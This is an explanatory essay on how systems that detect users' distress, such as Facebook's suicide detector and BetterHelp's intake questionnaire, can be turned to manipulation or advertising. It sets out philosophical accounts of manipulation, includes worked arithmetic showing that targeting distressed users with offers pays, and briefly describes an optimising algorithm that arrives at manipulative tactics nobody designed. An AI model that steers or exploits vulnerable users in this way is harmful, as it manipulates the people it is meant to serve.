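# How systems that watch over users' wellbeing can also manipulate them

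## How a wellbeing safeguard works, and what counts as manipulation

A wellbeing safeguard is a system that estimates a user's emotional state or risk of harm and acts on the estimate to protect that user. Social networks, gambling sites and chatbots use such systems. The system's action, called the intervention, may be to show a helpline number, pass the conversation to a more cautious AI model, hold back a promotional offer or alert a relative.

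People in distress can also be easier to sell to or keep online, so a company that can identify them to help them can use the same ability to profit from them. Vulnerability usually means a lasting or temporary condition that makes a person easier to harm or influence, and a safeguard in effect detects vulnerability and responds with a helpful message. It is hard to say whether a given use of this detection is manipulation, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. They disagree most clearly about influence that someone exerts secretly for another person's good.

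### The four-step loop

Every safeguard of this kind follows the same loop. It collects signals, such as the words a person types, their tone of voice, their face on camera, the hour they log in, the size of a bet, or their answer to a plain question about mood. From these it estimates how the person feels or how much at risk they are. This step, emotional-state detection, belongs to a research field called affective computing, and its accuracy is disputed. The system then chooses an intervention, which can be to do nothing. Finally, it measures the result, and its operators use the measurement to adjust the wording, the timing or the threshold for acting. The objective is the quantity they use to choose or judge interventions. Errors in the estimate affect every later step. A person whom the system wrongly flags as at risk, called a false positive, still gets the message or has a relative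 called.

Researchers in digital health have described this loop in the most detail. They call their version a just-in-time adaptive intervention, meaning support, usually through a phone, whose type, timing and amount change with the person's needs. Nahum-Shani and colleagues introduced a framework for designing one, and a review of mental-health applications, *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health*, sets out its six components. The distal outcome is the long-term goal, usually a clinical one, and the proximal outcome is a short-term goal that leads to it. Intervention options are the actions the system can take, and tailoring variables are the facts about the individual that determine when and how it takes them. *A Comparison of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions* defines the other two components. A decision point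 is a time at which the system has to choose an action, for example after each request for a self-report. A decision rule specifies which option goes to whom, and when. For someone giving up smoking, a rule might be to send a breathing exercise at nine in the evening if the reported craving is above seven out of ten, and otherwise to send nothing.

*Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* defines a state of vulnerability as a period in which a person is susceptible to a bad health outcome, and a state of opportunity as one in which they are susceptible to a good change. Receptivity is separate from both, and means that the person is able and willing to take in and use support at that moment. A gambler on a losing streak may be highly vulnerable but not receptive.

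*Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention* reports a two-week trial that combined these components for older adults affected by cognitive decline. A chatbot first asked a question to which "no" counted as vulnerability. It then asked whether the person felt able and willing to do an activity later that day. It suggested the activity, such as a half-hour walk, only if the first answer was "no" and the second was "yes". In the evening it asked whether the person had done the activity, and the answer was the proximal outcome. The trial was too short to measure a distal outcome.

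The participants in that trial knew the chatbot was assessing them because they were answering its questions. Much of the research also relies on what people report about themselves. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, a review of 62 interventions, found that 55% based their tailoring solely on such reports, while 13 used only passive monitoring. A commercial platform, by contrast, has a large store of passively gathered behavioural data and little reason to ask users questions. The review also suggests that knowledge of the benefits is limited, since 71% of the interventions were still being tested for feasibility, acceptability or usability.

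The six components do not determine whose interests the outcomes serve. *Optimizing Usability of Digital Health Interventions for Nondigitally Native Adults* lists rules for a health app in which the proximal outcome is use of the app. One rule sends a notification that leads straight to a relevant tool if the user has not opened the app for a day or so, and any engagement counts as success. Another pauses notifications for a few days after about a week of inactivity, because people's needs vary. Measuring use is defensible in a health app, since people must open it to get the treatment, but a shopping app could adopt the first rule unchanged.

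### The same detector with a different objective

A little notation makes the point exact. Let *x* be the signals the system collects and *s* the person's actual state, which nobody observes directly. The detector is a function *f* that turns signals into an estimate:

ŝ = f(x)

Let *U(s, a)* be the value that the operator places on taking action *a* when the person is in state *s*. The decision rule picks the action with the highest expected value, given the estimate:

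a* = argmaxₐ E[U(s, a) | ŝ]

For a safeguard, *U* is high when a person in crisis reaches help and low when the system alarms somebody who is fine. For a seller, *U* is income minus the cost of the message. Replacing the first *U* with the second changes the chosen action, but not *f* or the notification, banner or chat window that delivers the action, so the operator needs no new sensors or model. The two systems might come to differ over time, because a detector that engineers keep retraining on sales will track whatever predicts buying, which may not be distress. But the seller starts with a working detector that the safety budget has already paid for.

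An invented example shows when the swap is worth making. A platform has 1,000 users, 100 of whom are distressed. Sending a promotional offer costs 30p, and each sale earns £10. The offer persuades 2% of calm users to buy, compared with 6% of distressed users.

| Who gets the offer | Messages | Cost | Expected sales | Income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | £300 | 24 | £240 | −£60 |
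| Calm users only | 900 | £270 | 18 | £180 | −£90 |
| Distressed users only | 100 | £30 | 6 | £60 | +£30 |
| Users flagged by an imperfect detector (80 distressed, 90 calm) | 170 | £51 | 6.6 | £66 | +£15 |

At these prices, an offer breaks even when 3% of its recipients buy. The average across all users is 2.4%, so exploitation is profitable only with a detector to choose who receives the offer.

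The detector does not have to be very accurate for the seller to profit. If a share *p* of the people it flags really are distressed, the expected profit per message is £10 × (0.06*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)) − £0.30, or £0.40*p* − £0.10, which is positive once *p* passes one quarter. The seller in this example can therefore be wrong about nearly three in four of the people flagged and still make money, whereas a safeguard with that error rate would send most of its warnings to people who do not need them.

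A safeguard with a perfect detector would send a helpline message to the same 100 people. At 30p each, the messages would cost £30 and earn nothing, so changing the objective from helping these people to selling to them turns a £30 expense into a £30 profit. That profit depends on distressed people buying at three times the usual rate. If they bought at 2% like everyone else, the detector would be no use to a seller. How people actually respond has to be measured, and it presumably differs between products such as a casino bonus and a garden hose.

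### Persuasion, coercion, nudging and paternalism

Before calling the seller's version manipulation, or asking whether the helpline version could ever be manipulation too, we need to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) starts with two ways to influence a decision: changing the options, or changing how the person understands them. Persuasion can do either, as long as it is done openly. A manager who wants her sales staff to work late can argue that summer shoppers stay out longer, or she can offer overtime pay, and in both cases the staff consider what she has put to them and decide. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, as when she threatens to fire them, but the coerced person still understands the situation and can explain afterwards why they gave in. Cass Sunstein's *Manipulation* ties coercion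 more closely to actual or threatened force, and also stresses that it is normally blunt and involves no trick.

A nudge is gentler than coercion and relies less on argument than persuasion does. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein coined the term for any feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably alters their behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing the economic incentives. Their standard example is a cafeteria that puts certain foods at eye level. Defenders of nudging often point out that something has to be at eye level, and an app likewise has to put something at the top of the screen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) replies that the unavoidability of accidental influence does not justify deliberate influence. It gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one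 another, but a man on his way to a job interview is still not entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for that person's own good. It describes a motive, whereas the other terms describe methods, so it can combine with several of them. A seat-belt law is paternalistic coercion, and the cafeteria's layout is a paternalistic nudge if the manager put the salad at eye level for the customers' health. Paternalism in a betting app can take similar forms, and neither needs to be secret. A default deposit limit that the customer can lift in two taps is a nudge, while closing the account against the customer's will is much closer to coercion.

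### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues treat secrecy as central to manipulation, which they define as imposing a hidden influence on another person's decision-making. An influence is hidden if the target is unaware of it, or if the influencer has upset the ordinary assumptions by which the target could have become aware of it. Someone who doesn't know about an influence can't weigh it like any other consideration, and so acts on another person's reasons while believing them to be their own.

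Outsiders can rarely tell whether hidden influence in this sense has succeeded, so Susser and colleagues also define manipulative practices, as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. These strategies are hidden, exploit weaknesses in how people decide, and target the individual, though only the hiddenness is strictly necessary. Closer targeting makes them worse. For example, the ride-hailing company Uber sends drivers notifications urging them to stay on the road a little longer. Susser and colleagues consider these pushy but not manipulative, because the notifications are neither hidden nor much targeted. The researchers would worry if Uber secretly timed the same notifications to arrive when a driver had bills coming due. That timing would add an estimate of the driver's state to an existing message, which is the second step of the loop.

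On this account, well-intentioned influence can still be manipulation. Susser and colleagues imagine a person who loves martinis, worries about gaining weight, and plans an evening of drinking that she agrees she should skip. Her friends, without telling her why, post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them. She reads the articles and stays sober. Susser and colleagues conclude that her friends manipulated her, even though the information was accurate and she did what she herself thinks best. A wellbeing safeguard could work the same way if an app inferred that a user was about to break a resolution and, without telling her, filled her feed with articles that discouraged it. This would also be manipulation if the operator intended the steering to stay hidden.

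Sunstein has objected that hiddenness is too hard to define, because it is unclear whether a government that prints frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that the government need not, because the average smoker can tell roughly why the picture is there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the pictures to move people from smoking to drinking. By the same standard, a helpline banner that appears after someone types about suicide hides nothing important, even if the user doesn't know how the classifier works. Its influence would be hidden if its real purpose were to keep the user from leaving the app.

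### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards: a belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to what is relevant. He defined manipulation as trying to make someone's attitudes fall short of those standards. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls the theory influencer-centered because it uses the influencer's own standards.

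Trickery of this sort does not include nagging, sulking and peer pressure, which most people would also call manipulative even though they deceive nobody. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) addresses how both trickery and pressure can be forms of manipulation. Noggle's answer, which he developed further in 2025, is that both lead a person to make a mistake. Trickery leads them to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure leads them to act against their own better judgement because holding out has become too unpleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether all manipulative pressure works this way.

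By this test, the friends who post about calories are not manipulating the drinker. The articles are accurate, the friends think the worry they prompt is warranted, and the drinker makes no mistake. A safeguard that secretly promotes true and relevant information would not be manipulative either, and neither, it seems, would one that silently removed casino advertisements from a gambler's screen. A safeguard that exaggerated the danger to frighten someone into logging off would be manipulative, even if its designers meant well and it acted openly. Anne Barnhill's version of the account is more lenient. She counts an influence as manipulative only if it makes people fall short of the standards in ways that are typically, or in the circumstances probably, against their self-interest, so some exaggeration for the user's benefit might not count.

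### Indifference to reasons

Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that the hidden-influence view fails in ordinary cases. In one of his examples, Zaire works in online marketing and knows exactly how behavioural targeting operates. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why they are there and tries to ignore them, but she starts to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence view, an attempt the target sees through is not manipulation. He says this makes the charge depend on the victim's alertness and encourages governments to educate users when they should be dealing with the companies. This second objection applies to manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it, but less to their notion of a manipulative practice, which they judge by the strategy and not by whether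 it worked. Zaire's case is a problem for both concepts, because nothing about the strategy is hidden from her.

By Klenk's own definition, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method used reveals any reasons that person may have for doing it. The manipulator would have picked the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk applies this to notifications from the meditation app Headspace. The notifications are innocent if the designers send them because they remind users of reasons to be mindful, but manipulative if the designers would send anything that raised engagement.

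Paternalistic design often counts as manipulation under Klenk's test, because the designer does not care about showing people their reasons when other methods work better. Klenk grants that a well-meaning designer may still care a good deal about those reasons, in the sense of wanting what is good for people. The silently removed casino advertisements, which passed Noggle's test, therefore probably fail Klenk's. The calorie articles could pass or fail, depending on whether the friends chose them because they were informative or merely because they would work.

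Under the formal rule given earlier, a system that picks whatever action maximises *U* will disregard people's reasons unless *U* contains a term for those reasons. Neither a count of crises averted nor a count of sales contains such a term. So on Klenk's view, replacing a commercial objective with a protective one does not by itself stop a system from manipulating people. Critics can fairly say that this view makes far too much of ordinary life manipulative, including most of commerce. Klenk accepts the breadth because he does not treat "manipulative" as meaning "wrong". He suspects that parents of small children, who manipulate them constantly, are often right to do so.

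A further difficulty is that nobody may have intended the method an optimising system uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out layouts and notifications and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. It could easily end up using tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a person used them. Susser and colleagues require that somebody intend the influence to be hidden, so their definition doesn't easily cover tactics that no one designed to be hidden. Indifference is easier to attribute, because the indifference view set out in *Rethinking Manipulation* is based on the function a design performs, and a website can perform that function without anyone having planned it. Another option is to hold the designer responsible for not taking enough care to rule such tactics out.

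### Manipulation for the person's own good

On two of the three accounts, then, a safeguard can manipulate the person it protects, and on the third it can do so when it misleads the person or wears them down. This doesn't show that the safeguard is wrong. Sunstein separates whether an act is manipulative from whether it is wrong. A doctor might manipulate a patient, or a husband his wife, to reduce a serious risk to that person's health, and we can call this manipulation before deciding whether to condemn it.

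Few philosophers think manipulation stops being objectionable when it benefits the person manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Most people would say the friend did the right thing on balance, but that it would have been better to help her without manipulation. That second judgment would make no sense if manipulation were wrong only when it harms. Massimo Renzo objects to the friend's attitude, which is to aim at her happiness without treating her as someone free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

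*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes two objections to manipulation and paternalistic coercion. The Kantian objection is that they deprive people of agency and insult their dignity. The welfarist objection is that outsiders who override a person's choice usually know less about that person's life than the person does. A wellbeing safeguard mainly challenges the welfarist objection, because its rationale is that for a few hours the system may have better information about a crisis the user cannot see or will not admit. How far that is true depends on the quality of the detector, *f*. The Kantian objection would apply just as strongly if the detector were perfect.

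## Facebook: suicide detection and emotional targeting on one platform

In 2012 Facebook, whose parent company is now Meta, altered the emotional content of several hundred thousand people's feeds, without telling them, to see how they would react. In March 2017 it began using machine learning to find users who might be about to harm themselves. Two months later *The Australian* reported that Facebook sales executives had shown a media agency an analysis of young people's moods. All three projects used what people post on the platform, so Facebook is one of the first places to look for a company using a detector built to protect people to help it sell.

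### What the detector scans and how it scores a post

Facebook had long relied on friends and relatives to report worrying posts. The company's engineers explain in *Under the hood* (2018) that many posts went unreported or were reported too late. The problem became more urgent with live video. Dozens of users had broadcast suicide attempts since Facebook introduced live-streaming in early 2016, according to the law professor and physician Mason Marks in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019).

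The detector covers posts, their comments, and live video. Business Insider's *Inside Facebook's suicide algorithm* (2019) reported that the detector scored nearly every post in the United States and some other countries, in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. It may also cover private messages. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said in 2018 that Facebook scans them, but Marks only infers that this scanning is linked to suicide detection.

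The engineers began with a list of keywords, which failed on jokes about wanting to die because of too much homework. They then trained a classifier that splits a post into short runs of words and gives each run a weight, positive if it is more common in posts that express suicidal thoughts and negative if it is more common in other posts. A second classifier does the same for comments, where "Are you OK?" is a strong signal. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, combines the two scores with the hour, the day of the week and the type of post to produce a number between zero and one. Later versions added neural networks, one of them trained on comments from emergencies. Friends of people in immediate danger tended to write "Tell me where you are", while friends of people in less danger wrote "Call anytime".

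Facebook had few good examples for training its suicide detector. In *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, Catherine Card (2018) describes a small set of genuinely suicidal posts compared with every other text post on Facebook. The detector improved once the team narrowed the comparison group to posts that someone had reported and a reviewer had then judged harmless, because those included the homework jokes. But this meant the labels in the training data were reviewers' opinions. Facebook has no medical records to train on, so Marks suspects that the model predicts what users and moderators perceive as suicide risk, which may differ from the actual risk.

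A post that scores high enough goes to a human reviewer. Software also sorts the queue, and reports marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as quickly as others, according to *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, Guy Rosen's November 2017 announcement that Facebook was expanding the system beyond the United States. The reviewer can dismiss the post or have Facebook show its author a helpline number, advice, and a prompt to contact a friend, with suggested wording. If the danger looks immediate, a specialist team that includes people who have worked on crisis lines or in law enforcement can ask local emergency services for a wellness check, which usually means a visit from the police.

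Users could not opt out. A company spokeswoman told Business Insider that people opt in by using Facebook, but *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems* (Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues, 2021) says users generally seem unaware of the scanning. If a post scored too low for review, Facebook kept the score for 30 days but gave the user no sign that it existed. The company left the European Union out of the rollout, mainly because of EU data-protection law, according to Celedonia and colleagues. That law requires specific consent before a website collects sensitive data such as information about mental health.

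The system is still in use and now covers Instagram. Meta's *Suicide prevention* describes machine learning in use "in many countries", with human review and calls to emergency services much as before. Meta now alerts parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account if the teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time. It also trains its chatbots to recognise users who may be considering suicide and direct them to helplines. The description includes no count of wellness checks or accuracy figure.

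### What the counts of wellness checks leave out

Facebook published counts early on. Rosen reported over 100 wellness checks in a month, all prompted by the detector rather than by users' reports. Card put the total at over 1,000 by September 2018. Antigone Davis, the company's head of safety, cited 3,500 reports in the past year, or about ten a day, in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* that November. The last two figures are hard to reconcile unless "over 1,000" was a very loose minimum, the rate jumped that autumn, or Card and Davis were counting different things.

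None of these figures shows how many of the people were in danger. Facebook refused to release an accuracy rate, and Davis said that too much detail would let people "play games with the system". This is a poor reason to withhold the share of wellness checks that turned out to be emergencies, because that figure would not help anyone fool the software. Knowing the detector's signals could help, but Facebook's engineers had already published many of them.

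The company may not have known that share. Its spokeswoman told Marks that it rarely learns the outcome of a wellness check, because first responders usually keep it confidential. Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook had helped responders reach around 3,500 people "who needed help", but in most cases the company could not have confirmed that they needed it.

### Why most alarms about a rare event are false

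Some arithmetic shows why the missing figure matters. Let *r* be the share of people who are really at risk, *t* the share of those people whom the detector catches, and *e* the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. The proportion of flagged people who are really at risk is then

p = rt / (rt + e(1 − r))

Marks cites an official estimate that about 1.4 million American adults attempted suicide in 2015. If there were 245 million adults and the attempts were spread evenly over the year, about 110 in every million adults would make an attempt in any one week. The table shows the result for a million adults in one week, assuming the detector catches 90% of those who make an attempt, which would be remarkably good.

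| People wrongly flagged (*e*) | At risk and flagged | Not at risk but flagged | Share of flags that are right (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 100 | 50% |

A detector that is right about 99% of the people who are not at risk still produces about a hundred false alarms for every true one. Human review greatly reduces the false alarms. If reviewers kept 90% of the true cases in the first row and threw out 99% of the false ones, 89 true cases and 100 false ones would remain. Even then, more than half of any police visits would go to people who were not about to attempt suicide.

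These numbers are illustrative, and the real results could be better or worse. The detector scores posts, and people who write about suicide are more likely than the average adult to be at risk. The calculation also treats people who are thinking about suicide but will not attempt it as false alarms. By the same official estimate, 9.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2015, seven times as many as attempted it. Giving them a helpline number is still useful, though sending police might not be.

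Facebook evidently set a high threshold for calling the police. Even if all 3,500 reports had concerned Americans and been correct, they would have covered about 0.25% of a year's suicide attempts in the United States. The share is low partly because many people at risk never post about it, and because the total excludes people who only saw support options. Still, a platform that tries to avoid sending police to people who don't need them will miss most of the people it hopes to reach.

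Low mood is much more common than a suicide attempt, so detecting it is easier. If 10% of users are feeling low, a detector with the first row's error rates is correct for 91% of the people it flags. An advertiser targeting unhappy people could therefore use a much less accurate detector than a suicide-prevention team needs.

### Police visits, guarded speech and the argument for speed

A false alarm can do serious harm if it brings armed officers to someone's home. Marks describes several people whom American police shot dead after reports of a suicide threat or erratic behaviour. He also describes how officers checking on the former army intelligence analyst Chelsea Manning in 2018 entered her flat with guns drawn after people saw two of her tweets. None of those visits began with Facebook's detector, so they are evidence about wellness checks in general.

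Facebook's own alerts have led to police visits too. Marks reports that police in Ohio told a woman whom Facebook had flagged that they would take her to hospital by force if she refused to go, although she denied having suicidal thoughts. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* describes how a Facebook employee in Texas alerted Indian police to a 21-year-old man who had posted a suicide note, and officers went to his home. When Marks was writing, attempted suicide was a crime in several countries where the detector could operate, including Singapore and Malaysia, so calling the police to help a user might have led to that user's prosecution.

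Marks also worries that people who fear a visit from the police will stop talking openly about suicide, which could cut them off from friends who might help. He told MPR News that somebody should check for this possible side effect, but no one has measured it.

The main argument for the system is speed, since friends do not always report a post in time. Rosen says the software found some videos that might have gone unreported. Facebook told Business Insider that it had decided to "err on the side of" getting help to people quickly. Kyle McGregor, who directs a programme in paediatric mental health ethics at New York University, agreed that preventing even one or two more suicides would justify the loss of privacy. Dan Reidenberg, a suicide-prevention specialist who helped Facebook launch the programme, compared the company to a clinician who starts a rescue after judging that a patient is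 in danger. Natasha Duarte of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, answered that clinicians must follow health-privacy rules that do not apply to Facebook.

Speed is a good reason to act on a true alarm, but it doesn't help decide how many false alarms are acceptable or what the platform should do when it is unsure. Without data on outcomes, nobody outside the company can judge whether it has made those choices well. Marks would put gentle measures such as referrals to counselling ahead of police visits. That seems right given the arithmetic above, since an unneeded referral does its recipient very little harm.

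### The emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts on the site's main page. This experiment is the company's best-known work on users' emotions, and it had nothing to do with protecting them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the experiment, which tested whether emotions spread between people who are not interacting directly. The paper also describes it as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging.

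Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. One group saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each post of the targeted type had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID number. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

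People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand, and about four more negative words in every ten thousand. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect, of similar size. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations and the smallest 0.001, far too small for anyone to notice in a single person. The researchers wrote that even the smallest would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. The experiment measured only the words people posted, which are indirect evidence of their mood.

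The amount people wrote changed by a larger proportion. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words, while those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. Facebook depends on user activity, so it could use this result to keep people posting.

The dispute was mostly about consent. The researchers argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the three worked, had decided that its ethics rules for human research did not apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, accepted that a private company had no duty to follow the federal rules on human research, but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected informed consent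 and the chance to opt out.

The experiment looks like hidden influence as Susser and colleagues describe it, because users did not know about the change and could not easily have found out. Facebook assigned people at random and did not pick out anyone who was already sad, so this was not emotional targeting. The experiment does show that the company could adjust the emotional tone of a feed and measure the reaction.

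### The leaked analysis of young people's moods

The 23-page document that *The Australian* obtained in 2017 was more closely tied to selling. The Conversation's *Protecting young people's privacy as Facebook claims it can identify their anxieties* reports that it drew on data about 6.4 million young people at school, at university and in work. Its writers claimed they could tell when young people felt "stressed", "anxious", "useless" or a "failure". The newspaper said the document outlined how Facebook could identify moments when young people "need a confidence boost".

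Facebook confirmed that the research existed and that an advertiser had received it. Its *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* denied that the company had tools for targeting people by emotional state, and said that the data were anonymous and aggregated and that nobody had used the analysis to target advertisements. Facebook admitted that the research had skipped the company's review process. *Facebook says emotion targeting claims are "just rubbish"*, an article in the trade publication AdNews, gives the denial some support. AdNews asked several media buyers whether Facebook had ever presented emotion-based targeting to them, and all said no.

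Even if Facebook's account is true, aggregate data can still be useful to advertisers. AdNews understood that the document covered the moments in a week when users are most likely to feel happy, nervous or less confident. An advertiser who knows that young people tend to feel low on a certain evening can buy space that evening without knowing how any particular teenager feels. The suicide detector also considers timing, because experts told Facebook that the early hours and Sundays are common times for suicidal thoughts.

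### Sarah Wynn-Williams's testimony

The most serious accusation came from Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked on public policy at Facebook from 2011 to 2017. She told a US Senate subcommittee on 9 April 2025 that the company could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless, helpless or like failures, and that it shared this information with advertisers, presenting these moments as a good time to sell to them. She said that if a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, Facebook treated that as a cue for a beauty advertisement. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) records the exchange.

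Wynn-Williams (2025) went further in her written answers, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, saying that emotional targeting was widespread throughout her time at Facebook and drew on posts, deleted posts, photographs, private conversations and information bought from data brokers. She cited a patent application on inferring personality traits, including emotional stability, from what users write, and a piece of Facebook marketing research from 2016 on how brands can "tap into emotions". These sources support less than she alleged. Companies patent many things they never use, advice on emotional advertising has long been common, and neither source shows that Facebook sent a particular advertisement to a teenager because she was unhappy.

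Meta called the testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and referred to its 2017 denial, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state*. But Senator Charles Grassley (2025) published staff messages from the time of the leak that suggest the denial went further than staff could confirm. Joel Kaplan, then a vice-president for public policy, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it did not target people by insecurity or mood. Rob Sherman, the deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately."

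The messages do not prove that Facebook sold access to unhappy teenagers. Sherman may have meant that it did, that nobody had checked, or that nobody could rule it out in so large a system. The third reading is plausible because, as AdNews explains, advertisers could already choose audiences by their interests, the pages they liked and their activity on the platform. A company selling diet products could reach many insecure teenagers this way without Facebook labelling anybody insecure. Facebook could then truthfully say that it offered no tool for targeting emotions, even if teenagers saw the advertisements that Wynn-Williams described.

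Meta could settle part of this by releasing records. In a September 2025 statement carried by Capitol Releases, Grassley and two other senators said that Meta had not questioned the accuracy of the published messages but had not fully answered Grassley's questions. Grassley (2026) was still asking in July 2026.

### Whether suicide scores reached advertisers

No public evidence shows that Facebook used data from its suicide-detection system for advertising. Facebook has said publicly that it never uses suicide predictions for advertising, and Wynn-Williams's written list of the data behind emotional targeting does not include suicide scores. The feed experiment also took place five years before Facebook launched the detector, which counts against the idea that a safety tool became a sales tool. Facebook did receive mental-health data for advertising, but from another company, the therapy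 service BetterHelp.

Facebook could estimate distress from posts, change what people saw, and sell advertisers access to narrowly chosen audiences. These abilities could be used to help users or to manipulate them, but the case does not prove misuse. As far as outsiders can tell, company policy kept the suicide scores away from the advertising business. Marks credits Facebook for that policy but notes that its privacy scandals made its assurances harder to believe. American health-privacy law would not have protected the scores, because it covers hospitals and insurers, not a social network that infers suicide risk from posts.

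## BetterHelp and Crisis Text Line: data given for help and used for business

BetterHelp, the company that supplied Facebook with mental-health data, sells online therapy for $60 to $90 a week. Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers answer text messages from people in crisis. Both gathered information about people's distress to help them, but BetterHelp later used it to find customers, and Crisis Text Line later let a company it had helped create use it to build customer-service software.

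### What BetterHelp asked and promised

BetterHelp required everyone who signed up to fill in a questionnaire. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, quoted some of the questions in its 2023 complaint against the company. BetterHelp asked people whether they felt overwhelming sadness, grief or depression, had thoughts of being better off dead, took medication, or had been in therapy before. It used the answers to match each customer with a therapist. It also ran separate sites for Christians, LGBTQ people and teenagers.

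Between August 2017 and December 2020, BetterHelp assured people who reached the question about medication that their answers would "stay private between you and your counselor". It later narrowed this assurance to "your health information", then removed it in October 2021. On the three specialist sites, it promised never to share email addresses with anyone. It also displayed seals implying that it complied with HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, although no outside body had checked whether it did.

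BetterHelp displayed the assurances in large type but linked to its privacy policy in small, faint type at the bottom of the page. Until September 2020, it did not state in that policy that it might disclose health information for advertising.

### How BetterHelp turned answers into customers

According to the complaint, BetterHelp uploaded more than 7 million email addresses to Facebook in 2017 and 2018, and Facebook matched over 4 million of them to its users. BetterHelp also put tracking code on its pages that notified Facebook when a visitor did certain things, such as answering a question in a certain way or entering a credit card number. Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo received data too. The table gives some of the complaint's examples.

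| Period | What BetterHelp used or passed on | People | Platform | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Email addresses of all current and former customers | Nearly 2 million | Facebook | Asking them to refer their friends |
| January 2018 | Having opened an account without paying | Over 70,000 | Facebook | Advertising to them again |
| January 2019 | Email and IP addresses of visitors | About 5.6 million | Snapchat | Advertising to them again |
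| November 2018 to March 2020 | Having been in therapy before | Over 1.5 million | Facebook | Advertising to them again and improving the choice of audience |
| October 2018 to November 2020 | "Good" or "fair" finances | Over 3.5 million | Facebook | Finding similar people |
| November 2017 to October 2020 | Saying that their LGBTQ identity contributed to their mental-health concerns | About 600,000 | Facebook | Finding similar people |

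BetterHelp disguised some of this. It hashed the email addresses, converting each one into a fixed string of characters, but Facebook could still match the strings to its users, as Facebook's terms of service explained. The tracking code reported a "yes" to the question about previous therapy under the label "AddToWishlist". In July 2018 a junior marketing analyst told a Facebook employee what the label meant. BetterHelp had let this one analyst, a recent graduate who had never worked in marketing before, decide which health information to upload.

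The answers about money show how the objective had changed, because whether someone can afford therapy is very useful for predicting who will pay but doesn't indicate how much they need it. None of the complaint's examples involves the answers about depression or suicidal thoughts. But the FTC argued that even an email address revealed an interest in therapy, since BetterHelp collected addresses only from people who had taken steps to sign up.

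The FTC says BetterHelp gained tens of thousands of paying customers by using people's therapy history to find others like them. Facebook also benefited, because BetterHelp had accepted standard terms that let Facebook use the data for its own research and to improve its products.

### The order and BetterHelp's reply

The FTC finalized its order in July 2023. The order required BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds to people who had paid for the service between August 2017 and December 2020. The payment equaled about eight days of the company's 2020 revenue, which was over $345 million.

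The restrictions probably matter more than the money. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans BetterHelp from giving outside companies "treatment information" for any advertising, and from giving them other personal data to target ads at the person the data describe. Treatment information includes anything inferred from a customer's answers, so the ban would cover a distress score as well as the answers used to produce it. BetterHelp needs the customer's express consent for other disclosures to outside companies. It must get that consent separately from its terms of service and without a design that impairs the customer's choice. BetterHelp also had to tell companies that received data without such consent to delete the data.

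The advertising ban applies to disclosing data, so it does not stop BetterHelp from using its own records to market to its own customers, provided it has truthfully told them that it does so. OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT instead restricts where advertisements appear, barring them near sensitive topics.

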